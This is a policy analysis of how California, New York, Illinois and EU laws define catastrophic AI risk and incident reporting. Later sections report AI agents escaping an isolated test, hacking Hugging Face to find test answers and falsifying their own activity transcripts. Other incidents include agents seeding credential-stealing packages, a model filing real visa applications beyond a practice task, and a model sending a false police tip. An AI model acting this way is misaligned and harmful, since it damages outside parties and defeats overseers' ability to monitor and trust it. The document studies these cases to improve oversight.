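The staff's first example of loss of control is an accident of this type. An AI system that was supposed to win a boat-racing video game scored more points by driving in circles and hitting other boats, so it never finished the race. The staff warned that the same failure "could prove catastrophic" as AI takes on critical roles. The system was pursuing the goal its designers had given it, and did not escape or deceive anyone. A model that failed in this way while running a power grid might not be "evading" control, so SB 53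 might not cover the failure.

They gave another example under systemic risks. A few companies dominate the market for frontier models, and if many hospitals or banks rely on the same model, a single flaw could make them fail together. Such a failure could easily pass the severity threshold in one day, so neither the casualty number nor the single-incident rule would necessarily exclude it. It is outside the law only because a flaw is not one of the three listed causes.

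The committee justified the list by arguing that each category was a capability that had "required expert-level knowledge" before frontier models existed. That describes making a pathogen or attacking a well-defended network well, but not assault or theft, which people commit every day without expertise. The committee also argued that frontier models can act with little or no human prompting in ways that earlier technology could not, which is a better justification for including crimes. But this independence also makes accidents more likely, since there may be nobody watching when a model makes a mistake.

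### Why the list stayed short

A narrower definition made agreement easier, though the votes are only weak evidence of this. The Senate's 37 to 0 vote in May came before either version of the definition. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) gives an Assembly vote of 45 to 7 in September, a count from before the roll call was available, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. SB 1047 had passed with 16 votes against it in the Assembly and 9 in the Senate, so SB 53 drew nine fewer opposing votes in the Assembly but only one fewer in the Senate.

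The trade groups' letters are better evidence. In July the groups devoted a whole section to the definitions of harm. By September they no longer asked for a shorter list. They still opposed the bill unless it was amended, but they objected to other things, such as its penalties, its protection of trade secrets and its focus on large companies. Anthropic supported SB 53 and praised it for relying on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. That praise is for the bill's duties and doesn't depend on how many harms it covers, so the milder duties may have done as much as the short list to win companies over.

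The trade groups also argued that a focused safety plan works better than one that tries to cover everything. This argument has some merit, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or failing to report an incident, so it needs to know which harms count. In July, Chamber of Progress complained that the definition was vague. It objected partly to the phrase "materially likely", which does not appear in the July 8 definition. It also objected, fairly, that evasion of human control had no clear technical criteria, and the September amendments did not fix this. The enacted law doesn't define "expert-level", "cyberattack" or "evading" either, so parts of the list remain unclear.

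The argument from enforceability is also weaker for SB 53 than it was for SB 1047. Because SB 1047 restricted the release of models, each harm added to it was another possible reason to withhold a model. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they approach the risks and then follow that description. If the law also covered large accidents, a developer would have to explain how it tests a model's reliability in places like water plants, but it could choose the tests itself. Developers would probably write vaguer frameworks, though, since they can be fined for breaking specific promises.

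Finally, Wiener had to get the bill past Governor Newsom, who had vetoed the last one. Wiener's statement for SB 53 quotes the governor's working group on "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control", and the bill's sponsors told legislators that it aimed to address these risks. Newsom would have found it awkward to reject a list that his own experts had helped to justify, so using their examples was safer than writing another catch-all.

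Almost all the recorded pressure to change the list came from people who wanted it shorter. No supporter quoted in either committee analysis asked the legislature to add accidents or diffuse harms. The registered supporters included labour unions, privacy groups and children's advocates, whose main concerns are mostly outside the list. They may have thought a narrow law was better than none, or that separate laws could deal with jobs, privacy and children.

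The working group offers some support for that second view. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that existing regulators could handle many of the risks discovered after release, without new powers specific to AI. But their plan depended on a reporting system to reveal those risks. The committee's July analysis quotes them on such systems in other fields, where governments collect reports of "equipment malfunctions, near misses, and other unforeseen hazards". SB 53 requires reports on a much narrower set of events. A health regulator may have enough power to act on a model that gives dangerous medical advice, but SB 53 will often not require the developer to report the problem to anyone.

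Legislators may also be slow to notice if the list becomes outdated. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

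## New York and Illinois: how one state's list became the common one

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The act's original definition of covered harm was broader than SB 53's in most respects. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten act takes its definition from SB 53 almost word for word, and Illinois copied the same definition the following summer.

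### The definition New York first passed

The text that both houses passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways:

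- Weapons. Somebody creates or uses a CBRN weapon.
- Crimes by the model. With "no meaningful human intervention", a model does something that would be a crime under New York's penal law if a human had done it. The crime must require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Soliciting such a crime counts, as does aiding and abetting it.

The list was closed, but its second item covered much of a criminal code. New York's penal law includes arson, reckless manslaughter and criminal mischief, which can mean recklessly damaging someone else's property. If an unsupervised model ignored a series of warnings and wrecked $2 billion worth of power-grid transformers, the damage would probably have counted as a critical harm, even though nobody intended it. Like SB 1047, the list did not cover ordinary carelessness.

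The act had no separate category for cyberattacks or for evading control. If a model hacked a bank on its own, that would usually have been covered as a computer crime under the penal-code category. A model's escape from its developer's control counted only if the model then committed a crime or somebody used it to make a weapon. Developers still had to describe how they tested for escape.

When another person inflicted the harm, such as a terrorist who used the model to make a nerve agent, the harm had to pass the substantial-factor and foreseeability tests. The person's conduct also had to be something the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated through a different design, security measures or safety protocols. This last condition is fair to developers, who shouldn't be blamed for what they couldn't prevent, but it might have weakened the act's ban on releasing models that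 posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If no safeguard could stop terrorists from misusing a model, the resulting deaths might not have counted as a critical harm, and the ban might not have applied to the most dangerous models. A court could have avoided this result by treating the decision to withhold a model as a safety protocol.

### What the amendment changed

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the whole original article and puts a new one in its place. The two definitions compare as follows:

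| | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths and serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $1 billion to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, leaving out equity value |
| Number of events | No limit | A single incident |
| Causal link | Caused or materially enabled, with three extra conditions if another person inflicts the harm | A foreseeable and material risk that the developer will materially contribute |
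| Weapons | Somebody creates or uses a CBRN weapon | The model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one |
| Conduct by the model | Any penal-law crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | A cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Evading control | Not a category | A category |
| Other exclusions | None | Publicly available information, lawful federal activity, and harm from combined software to which the model did not materially contribute |

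New York kept all four crimes that California names, including extortion. The amendment is broader than the original in some ways. It covers harms about half as large, and it covers a model that escapes control and kills people without committing a recognisable crime. It also drops the three conditions for harm by another person. A developer assessing the risk of a terrorist attack no longer has to ask whether the attack would be a "probable" consequence of its work.

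For accidents, though, the amendment is mostly narrower. Suppose that a human operator in the model's place in the water case would have been reckless, having seen the alarm and carried on. Reckless manslaughter was a qualifying crime under the original act, but 70 deaths were too few unless at least 30 survivors were seriously injured. The amended act would count 70 deaths as enough, but its list of crimes doesn't include manslaughter. It also doesn't cover the ruined transformers, unless the model was evading control or a court calls its conduct a cyberattack. The new single-incident rule also excludes some slow harms, such as an unsupervised model's year of small frauds, whose losses the state could have added up under the original act.

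Legislators also made concessions unrelated to the definition. They dropped the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. As Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out, the act also no longer covers smaller models that developers distil from frontier models. The original covered these if the computing used to make them cost more than $5 million.

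### Why New York took California's text

New York's governor can demand changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. As MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains, she signs the original, and legislative leaders introduce a second bill, called a chapter amendment, with the agreed changes. The legislature isn't formally obliged to pass the second bill, but no legislature has failed to do so. Governor Hochul has asked for such changes to about one in seven bills sent to her.

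Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with wording nearly identical to SB 53, according to people who described the proposal to Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). The sponsors, state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, initially rejected it. *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (City & State, 2025) describes a stalemate in which the governor treated her proposal as a best offer.

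One of Hochul's two reasons for the rewrite, given in her signing memorandum, was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She seems to have been thinking mainly of developers' duties, because the remedy she went on to describe was to have developers publish frameworks with standardised criteria (quoted in Berman and Oberfield (2025), *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The new definition of harm is also more specific, since it names four crimes instead of referring to a whole criminal code, but New York may have adopted it only because it came with the rest of California's text.

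The other reason she gave was that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that lobbyists for technology companies had argued that uniform state bills would give the industry certainty. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". Companies also had a more direct interest, because the text they wanted states to share was much weaker than the alternative.

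The sponsors won some of their demands. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. Their safety frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the law. The sponsors lost the ban on unsafe releases and the use of computing costs to decide which companies are covered. The law uses a revenue threshold instead, which can miss a startup that has raised billions from investors but sells very little.

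Bores told City & State that the deal "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling", and Gounardes called the law the strongest in the country. Their joint press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists what New York adds to California's law but doesn't mention the shorter list of crimes, and neither does City & State's account of the sponsors' losses. The release still described the law as covering "automated criminal activity", which fits the original definition better than the new one, and quoted a warning about "large-scale labour market impacts", a diffuse harm that neither version covers. The sponsors may have thought the list mattered less than the release ban, or preferred to talk about what they had won.

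### Illinois's copy and its audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same thresholds, three categories, named crimes and exclusions as the amended RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) includes fraud in its summary of the crimes, but the statute does not name fraud and covers it only when it amounts to theft by false pretense or another listed crime.

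Illinois adds an annual audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require such independent audits. The RAISE Act bill that passed had no audit requirement, although Cooley credits the original act with one. From January 1, 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor in which it has no financial interest. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied, what it got wrong and how good its internal controls are.

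The audit adds no new kind of catastrophe to the list. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, whose duties are largely those of SB 53. All of those duties concern catastrophic risk, except the duty to publish basic facts about each new model.

If a developer had never tested how its model behaves in a water plant, an auditor would have no breach to report unless the developer had promised such tests. Even then, the developer could argue that a promise about ordinary accidents isn't part of its framework, because the statute defines the framework as protocols for catastrophic risks. The developer could also delete the promise the next year.

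The one partial exception is that the framework must cover how the developer responds to critical safety incidents. These include loss of control of a model, or tampering with or theft of its weights, that injures even one person. The auditor can therefore check plans for some harms well below the 50-casualty threshold. But the audit still doesn't cover terrible mistakes by a model that stays under control.

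State senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, said it puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Large accidents are often preventable, so her reasoning would also support covering them.

### The same words under three criminal codes

The three states define the named crimes differently, so the definition is less uniform than it looks. None of the statutes specifies which criminal law applies, but courts would presumably start with their own state's.

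Assault is the clearest example. In California it means an attempt to injure somebody violently. In New York it includes recklessly causing an injury, or causing one through criminal negligence with a dangerous instrument, which can be a chemical. In Illinois it means making somebody reasonably fear an attack, and injuring them is a separate crime called battery, which SB 315 does not list.

A New York court might therefore be able to treat the poisoned water as an assault on 70 people, if the imagined operator was reckless or grossly negligent. That would restore part of what the amendment seemed to remove. An Illinois court would have much more trouble doing so. Legislators probably didn't intend either result, since "theft by false pretense" is a Californian phrase and New York's penal law generally calls such thefts larceny. A developer that wants one reading of the definition for all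 three states will have to wait for the courts or plan for the widest reading.

### One standard or one gap

States have good reasons to share a definition. A developer usually releases the same model everywhere, so assessing it separately for each state makes little sense. Cooley concludes that a "harmonized compliance approach is feasible" under the California and New York laws. Common definitions also make incident reports comparable, which matters when serious incidents are rare and each state may see only a few. A text that one governor has already signed is also easier to pass elsewhere. Illinois didn't have to fight over the definition again, which may have made it easier to add an audit. Before the signing, Pritzker said that Congress ought to pass similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald, and three large states with the same text give Congress an obvious model.

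However, the argument from compliance costs is weaker than it sounds, because the states' laws still differ on reporting deadlines, maximum fines, fees and ownership disclosures. Companies will mostly handle the different deadlines by meeting the strictest one, and they could handle different lists of harms the same way, with one framework that covers the widest list. A wider New York list would not have forced a developer to break California's law. It would have given developers more risks to assess, which is a real burden, but that is an objection to any longer list, even one that all three states adopted.

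The drawback of a common list is that any harm California left out is now missing from all three states' laws. If New York had kept its reference to the penal law, the states could have compared results after a few years and seen whether developers found the broader category unworkable or just wrote a few extra pages about reliability and carried on. The three statutes also don't represent three separate judgments that most accidents should be left out. New York's legislature had voted for a category that included reckless and grossly negligent accidents, and it accepted California's list as part of a bargain with the governor.

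The best reply is that the alternative may have been a veto, which would have left New York with no list at all. That probably justifies the sponsors' decision to take the deal, but it doesn't show that the shared list is right. Uniformity will also make the list harder to correct, because the first state to add accidents will be accused of bringing back the patchwork of state laws. On balance, the shared definition saves developers a modest amount of work, but the public loses a useful chance to see how a different list would work.

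New York and Illinois have better ways than California to notice the gap in the list of harms. New York's new office must publish a report every year from 2028 with any recommended updates to the law, and Illinois's emergency management agency must do the same from 2029. Either could recommend adding harms to the list. New York's office can also make rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so it might ask for information about large accidents without waiting for the legislature. Developers would probably challenge such a rule. The statute's examples, such as follow-up information after a critical safety incident, all build on existing duties, and an office that can only implement the law cannot rewrite its definition of catastrophic risk.

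## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: a near miss tests the reporting rules

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents got out of a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 1,200 agents were involved and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

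Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were probably looking for the answers to their test, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* explains. The agents were active in the company's systems for about two and a half days. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to such tests, and there are no reports that anyone was hurt. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its AI was responsible, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

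The incident was a real break-in at Hugging Face, but under a law about catastrophic risk it was at most a near miss, an event that could have caused covered harm but did not. People can reasonably disagree about how near it was. Five datasets are far short of $1 billion in damage, and agents hunting for test answers had no obvious reason to shut down a hospital. But hundreds of agents had attacked an outside company without being told to, and OpenAI itself later called the attack a "warning shot". SB 53 had been in force since January, but the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

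### SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of event, and an unintended cyberattack that kills nobody probably falls outside all of them:

- Interference with model weights. Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was injured, so it would make no difference if the agents had copied weights.
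- Harm from a catastrophic risk. A cyberattack by unsupervised agents is one of the causes on SB 53's list, so the incident had the right kind of cause. It fell short on size, since it killed nobody and apparently did nothing like $1 billion of damage.
- Loss of control. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the statute counts this only if it causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring it out.

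Deception comes closest. LawAI mentions that some agents falsified the transcripts of their own activity, which looks like deceiving whoever was monitoring them. The exception for tests of deception probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking. It is harder to tell whether the incident meets the condition about increased risk. One could argue that an unsupervised attack by 700 agents showed a much greater danger than anyone had assumed. OpenAI could answer that the agents did little damage and that the test revealed an existing risk. The statute gives no baseline for measuring the increase, and LawAI thinks a developer cannot make this judgment with confidence.

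Lawyers are also unsure whether the law covered the main model. SB 53 requires companies to report an incident only if it involves a frontier model. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and LawAI points out that public data does not settle whether that model passed the frontier threshold of 10^26 operations. If it didn't, OpenAI would have had no duty under SB 53 to report its actions, even if the attack had killed people. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and might have brought the incident within the law, but only if that model passed the threshold. The problem will probably get worse, because training is becoming more efficient and LawAI expects models below the threshold to overtake today's frontier models soon.

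Even when an incident qualifies, the state doesn't learn much. According to LawAI, the developer only has to report when it happened, why it qualifies and whether the model was in internal use, along with a "short and plain" description. The Office of Emergency Services has no power under SB 53 to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The office might have had some warning about a model like this one from the regular summaries on internal models, but those cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make. A developer can therefore limit what the state learns by examining its internal models less thoroughly.

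Wiener told Pho that the narrower law was a mistake. SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the attack, because it required developers to report a model that acted without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt. But the behaviour also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, and a similar condition makes SB 53's deception category so uncertain. SB 1047 also used the same compute threshold as SB 53, so the doubt about the internal model would have remained.

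### The European "serious incident"

OpenAI did report the incident to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models. This makes the European rules look better than California's, but it is hard to show that they required OpenAI to do so.

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk (a much broader concept than catastrophic risk) to report any "serious incident" without undue delay. Legislators first wrote the Act for AI systems, meaning products set up for a particular use. They added the rules on models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 but did not adapt the definition of a serious incident, which still requires that an incident lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes.

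The EU rules require a report if an incident causes one death or one serious injury to health, a far lower threshold than SB 53's 50 casualties, but this incident caused neither. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure also counts, but LawAI says EU law does not yet class Hugging Face as critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights count too, though nothing on the public record points to a serious enough breach. The last reportable outcome is serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, at least in the rules for AI systems. The agents broke into computers without physically damaging them, so on that reading the EU rules did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

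The Commission has tried to fill this gap through its guidelines. Paragraph 103 adds "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which someone, or the model itself, copies the model's weights out of a secure environment. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission alone enforces these rules, so a developer that ignored its interpretation would be taking a risk.

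An attack by a model on another company may not count as a breach "related to the model". LawAI argues that the prefix "self" shows that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. That argument is weak, because a model that copies out its own weights is still breaching its own developer's security. The code of practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI has signed, provides better support. Measure 9.3 requires a report if a model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach, and LawAI also notes that the code lists cyber offences by a model among the risks that developers must address. Reporting such attacks would also serve the rule's purpose, which is to help regulators learn about dangerous models. A developer still has to decide how bad a breach must be to count as serious, and neither document gives a clear test. LawAI suggests looking at the number of agents,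 whether they escaped their isolation and whether they falsified transcripts. An attack could therefore be serious because of how the model behaved, even if the victim lost very little.

It is also unclear whether the Act applied to these models. It mainly covers models that a developer has placed on the EU market, and OpenAI had not released the internal model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement was enough to trigger the duty to report, and that an honest report would have had to describe the internal model too. That reading seems fair for this incident, but if the next attack involves only unreleased models, a developer could claim that it has no duty to report.

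OpenAI's report is weak evidence that the European definition works, because Hugging Face had made the intrusion public before OpenAI announced its part, leaving OpenAI little secrecy to protect. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents had flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this. The RubyGems incident looks reportable on LawAI's broad reading of the definition, since the model was again the attacker, but a lawyer who took the four outcomes literally could have advised OpenAI not to report it.

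### What California may change

In September, Newsom responded to the hacks with Executive Order N-9-26, directing state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including ways to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. He also asked for proposals on outside evaluators and an emergency "kill switch", both of which had been in the bill he vetoed. Wiener praised the order and said he was glad policymakers were still using the framework he had laid out in 2024.

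LawAI answered the order with a detailed proposal, and its central idea is to define incidents by things that people can observe. A developer would have to report any of these events, whether or not harm results:

- somebody gains access to, changes or copies the weights of an unreleased model without permission
- a model circumvents its developer's controls
- a model carries out a cyberattack autonomously
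- critical infrastructure suffers damage or disruption

Under LawAI's proposal, the Hugging Face attack would qualify as both a circumvention of controls and an autonomous cyberattack, and OpenAI would not have had to estimate how much it increased the chance of a catastrophe. LawAI would also extend the duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those still in training, which would remove the doubt over the 10^26-operation threshold. The Office of Emergency Services could add new kinds of incident by regulation. That would ease a weakness of the present law, which lets only the legislature change the list.

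Another part of the proposal covers single deaths, serious injuries and substantial property damage, but only when they result from a cause SB 53 already lists or from automated AI research. This part would therefore leave out most ordinary accidents. The water case might be an exception, because the poisoning could count as a disruption of critical infrastructure even though no one lost control of the model.

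The state's own recommendations are in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report the Government Operations Agency prepared with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsom released it on November 18. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists a proposal to "expand safety incident reporting" alongside mandatory standards, independent testing and a power to shut models down. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical incident. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate any emergency shutdown and identify lessons.

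A shorter deadline would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because the state considered the attack below the threshold in the law's present definition. For the law to cover similar attacks, legislators would have to add events that hurt nobody.

The recommendations also cover only catastrophic risk. CalMatters notes that the report does not explore automated discrimination, job losses or threats to children's safety and mental health. The report's coauthors argue that once California has credentialed auditors who test models for catastrophic risk, evaluating models for other harms will be easier. The auditors' expertise could plausibly carry over, but developers will mostly pay for the tests that the law requires.

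None of this is binding until the legislature acts. Lawmakers can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting" into law. Wiener has won a seat in Congress and pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

### What regulators could learn from near misses

Before California passed SB 53, the governor's working group had held up the reporting systems in aviation and healthcare as models, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. Regulators in those fields collect reports of near misses because serious accidents are rare and near misses are much more common. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an accident reveals what failed once, while near misses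 can show "what nearly fails repeatedly". With enough reports, a regulator could see which safeguards usually catch an escaping agent and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm.

This matters particularly for SB 53, because the law requires little else. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. If developers have to report an escape only after it has injured somebody, the state gets that evidence too late to prevent the first injury. Regulators have also learned a good deal about how agents behave from an incident that harmed almost nobody. They learned it through voluntary disclosures, which *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, considers unreliable. The brief recommends mandatory reporting of near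 misses, including those in training, testing and internal use, and independent investigations of the serious ones.

The figures in a recent lawsuit support GovAI's worry. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators about more than 80. The allegations are unproven, and the larger figure does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. If the figures are roughly right, though, OpenAI had publicly reported only about a third of the incidents.

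### Too many reports

The same figure gives a rough idea of the workload. A state office could read 80 reports from one company, even in a single year. But if a company runs thousands of agents, they might try to get around restrictions many times a day and usually fail. If every blocked attempt were a reportable near miss, the important reports would be hard to find, and engineers would spend time on paperwork that they could have spent fixing the problem.

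On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two federal security agencies tried to draw this line in voluntary guidance for developers. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the definitions. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise either the limits its operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it. Neither requires harm, so the guidance avoids the gap in SB 53. The word "significant" should exclude trivial cases, but it also brings back some of the judgment that LawAI wanted to remove.

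An incident at Anthropic shows how hard it is to classify borderline cases. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Hoefer thinks this looks like a control incident under the federal definition. It is less clearly one under LawAI's list, because the model didn't attack anything and may not have circumvented any control if nothing was blocking it from the real website. A list of observable events gives developers more certainty, but it can miss strange behaviour that isn't on it.

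LawAI proposes adding near misses to the reporting rules, along with a catch-all for any other incident that, in the developer's own opinion, bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. Relying on the developer's opinion avoids legal uncertainty, since a developer cannot break the rule by misjudging what a court will think. But a company that would rather stay silent can decide that an incident wasn't material, so the catch-all would be hard to enforce and would mostly help with companies that already want to report.

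A more practical compromise might be for developers to report completed escapes and attacks one by one within 48 hours, and near misses in batches every few months, with counts for the routine ones and details for the worst. The batches would fit in the quarterly risk reports that LawAI already wants large developers to send the state. Regulators would still see patterns, and a developer unsure whether something was a near miss would lose little by including it.

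The federal definition also leaves out actions that an outside attacker directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent read. This makes sense for research, because a model that somebody tricked needs a different fix from one that broke the rules by itself. But it would work poorly for mandatory reporting, since a developer may need weeks to find out whether somebody tricked the model. Developers should report the attack to the state before they know its cause.

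### Confidentiality and the cost of candour

A useful report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would find the same information just as valuable. Bonta's lawsuit makes this a practical concern. He sued under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and neither law requires 50 casualties. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and complained that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had found. Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to look hard for such problems.

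SB 53 already gives developers some protection. Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, and officials who pass them on must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. But LawAI notes that the state cannot share a report with other developers exposed to the same failure, and that the public gets only a combined annual summary. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but here it also keeps the lesson from the people who most need it. LawAI proposes confidential alerts to exposed developers and anonymized findings for everyone else. That seems better than publishing the reports, which might show attackers a weakness before it is fixed.

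Protection from penalties is more controversial. GovAI suggests piloting "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports, and LawAI makes a similar suggestion for Europe, where filing a report already doesn't count as admitting wrongdoing. A broad safe harbor would be too generous, since a company could run a reckless test, report the result and escape any penalty. The American aviation scheme deals with this by excluding crimes, accidents and deliberate violations. An AI version could likewise protect reports of near misses while leaving developers liable for damage they cause, so Hugging Face would keep any claim it has against OpenAI.

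Any reporting system that relies on developers will miss some incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting that also covers freely available models and the agents people build with them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If somebody ran such a worm on private computers, the model's developer might never know about it, and so couldn't report it.

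Even developers who run their own agents don't always notice what the agents do. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Under SB 53, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so cutting it from 15 days to 48 hours would not have shortened the two months before Anthropic noticed. LawAI's proposal would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by not looking.

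## The European Union: a wide definition of systemic risk and a narrower code of practice

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk in general terms, without a casualty number or a list of causes like the one American legislators wrote. It requires the companies behind the most advanced models to assess and reduce any risk that fits the definition. Companies would struggle to plan around such a general definition, so the Act provides for a code of practice that explains how to comply. Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks, three of which resemble those on California's list, and must then look for others themselves.

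### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition is one long sentence, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces with the Act's other definitions. It has four parts:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do, so the standard rises whenever somebody releases a better model.
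- The risk must have a significant impact on the EU's market. This can come from the models' reach, meaning roughly how many people and businesses use them, or from negative effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable".
- The negative effects must be on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Fundamental rights include privacy, free expression and freedom from discrimination.
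- The impact must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the provider (the Act's word for a developer) through the firms that build products on the model to the people who use them.

The definition doesn't depend on a death toll or on what an imagined human operator was thinking, so the question in the water case would be how far the problem could spread. If one utility connected the model to a faulty sensor, the accident is local and probably not systemic, even with 70 people dead. But if the model tends to accept bad readings and hundreds of European utilities use it, the same flaw could poison people in many cities, and the last three parts of the definition would be easy to meet.

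The first part is harder because "specific to" has at least two plausible meanings. It could mean that the risk wouldn't exist without the most advanced capabilities. That reading would exclude many accidents and most discrimination, since much simpler software has misread sensors and discriminated against job applicants. It could also mean that advanced capabilities make the risk substantially worse, for example because utilities hand over control of a plant only when a model seems good enough to run it.

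The second reading better fits the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start. In Recital 110, the legislators wrote that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of the next recital, describes reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities when deciding whether a model presents systemic risks. But recitals only help to interpret a law and cannot override its articles, and Article 3 requires a link to advanced capabilities in every case.

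### Accidents and diffuse harms among the examples

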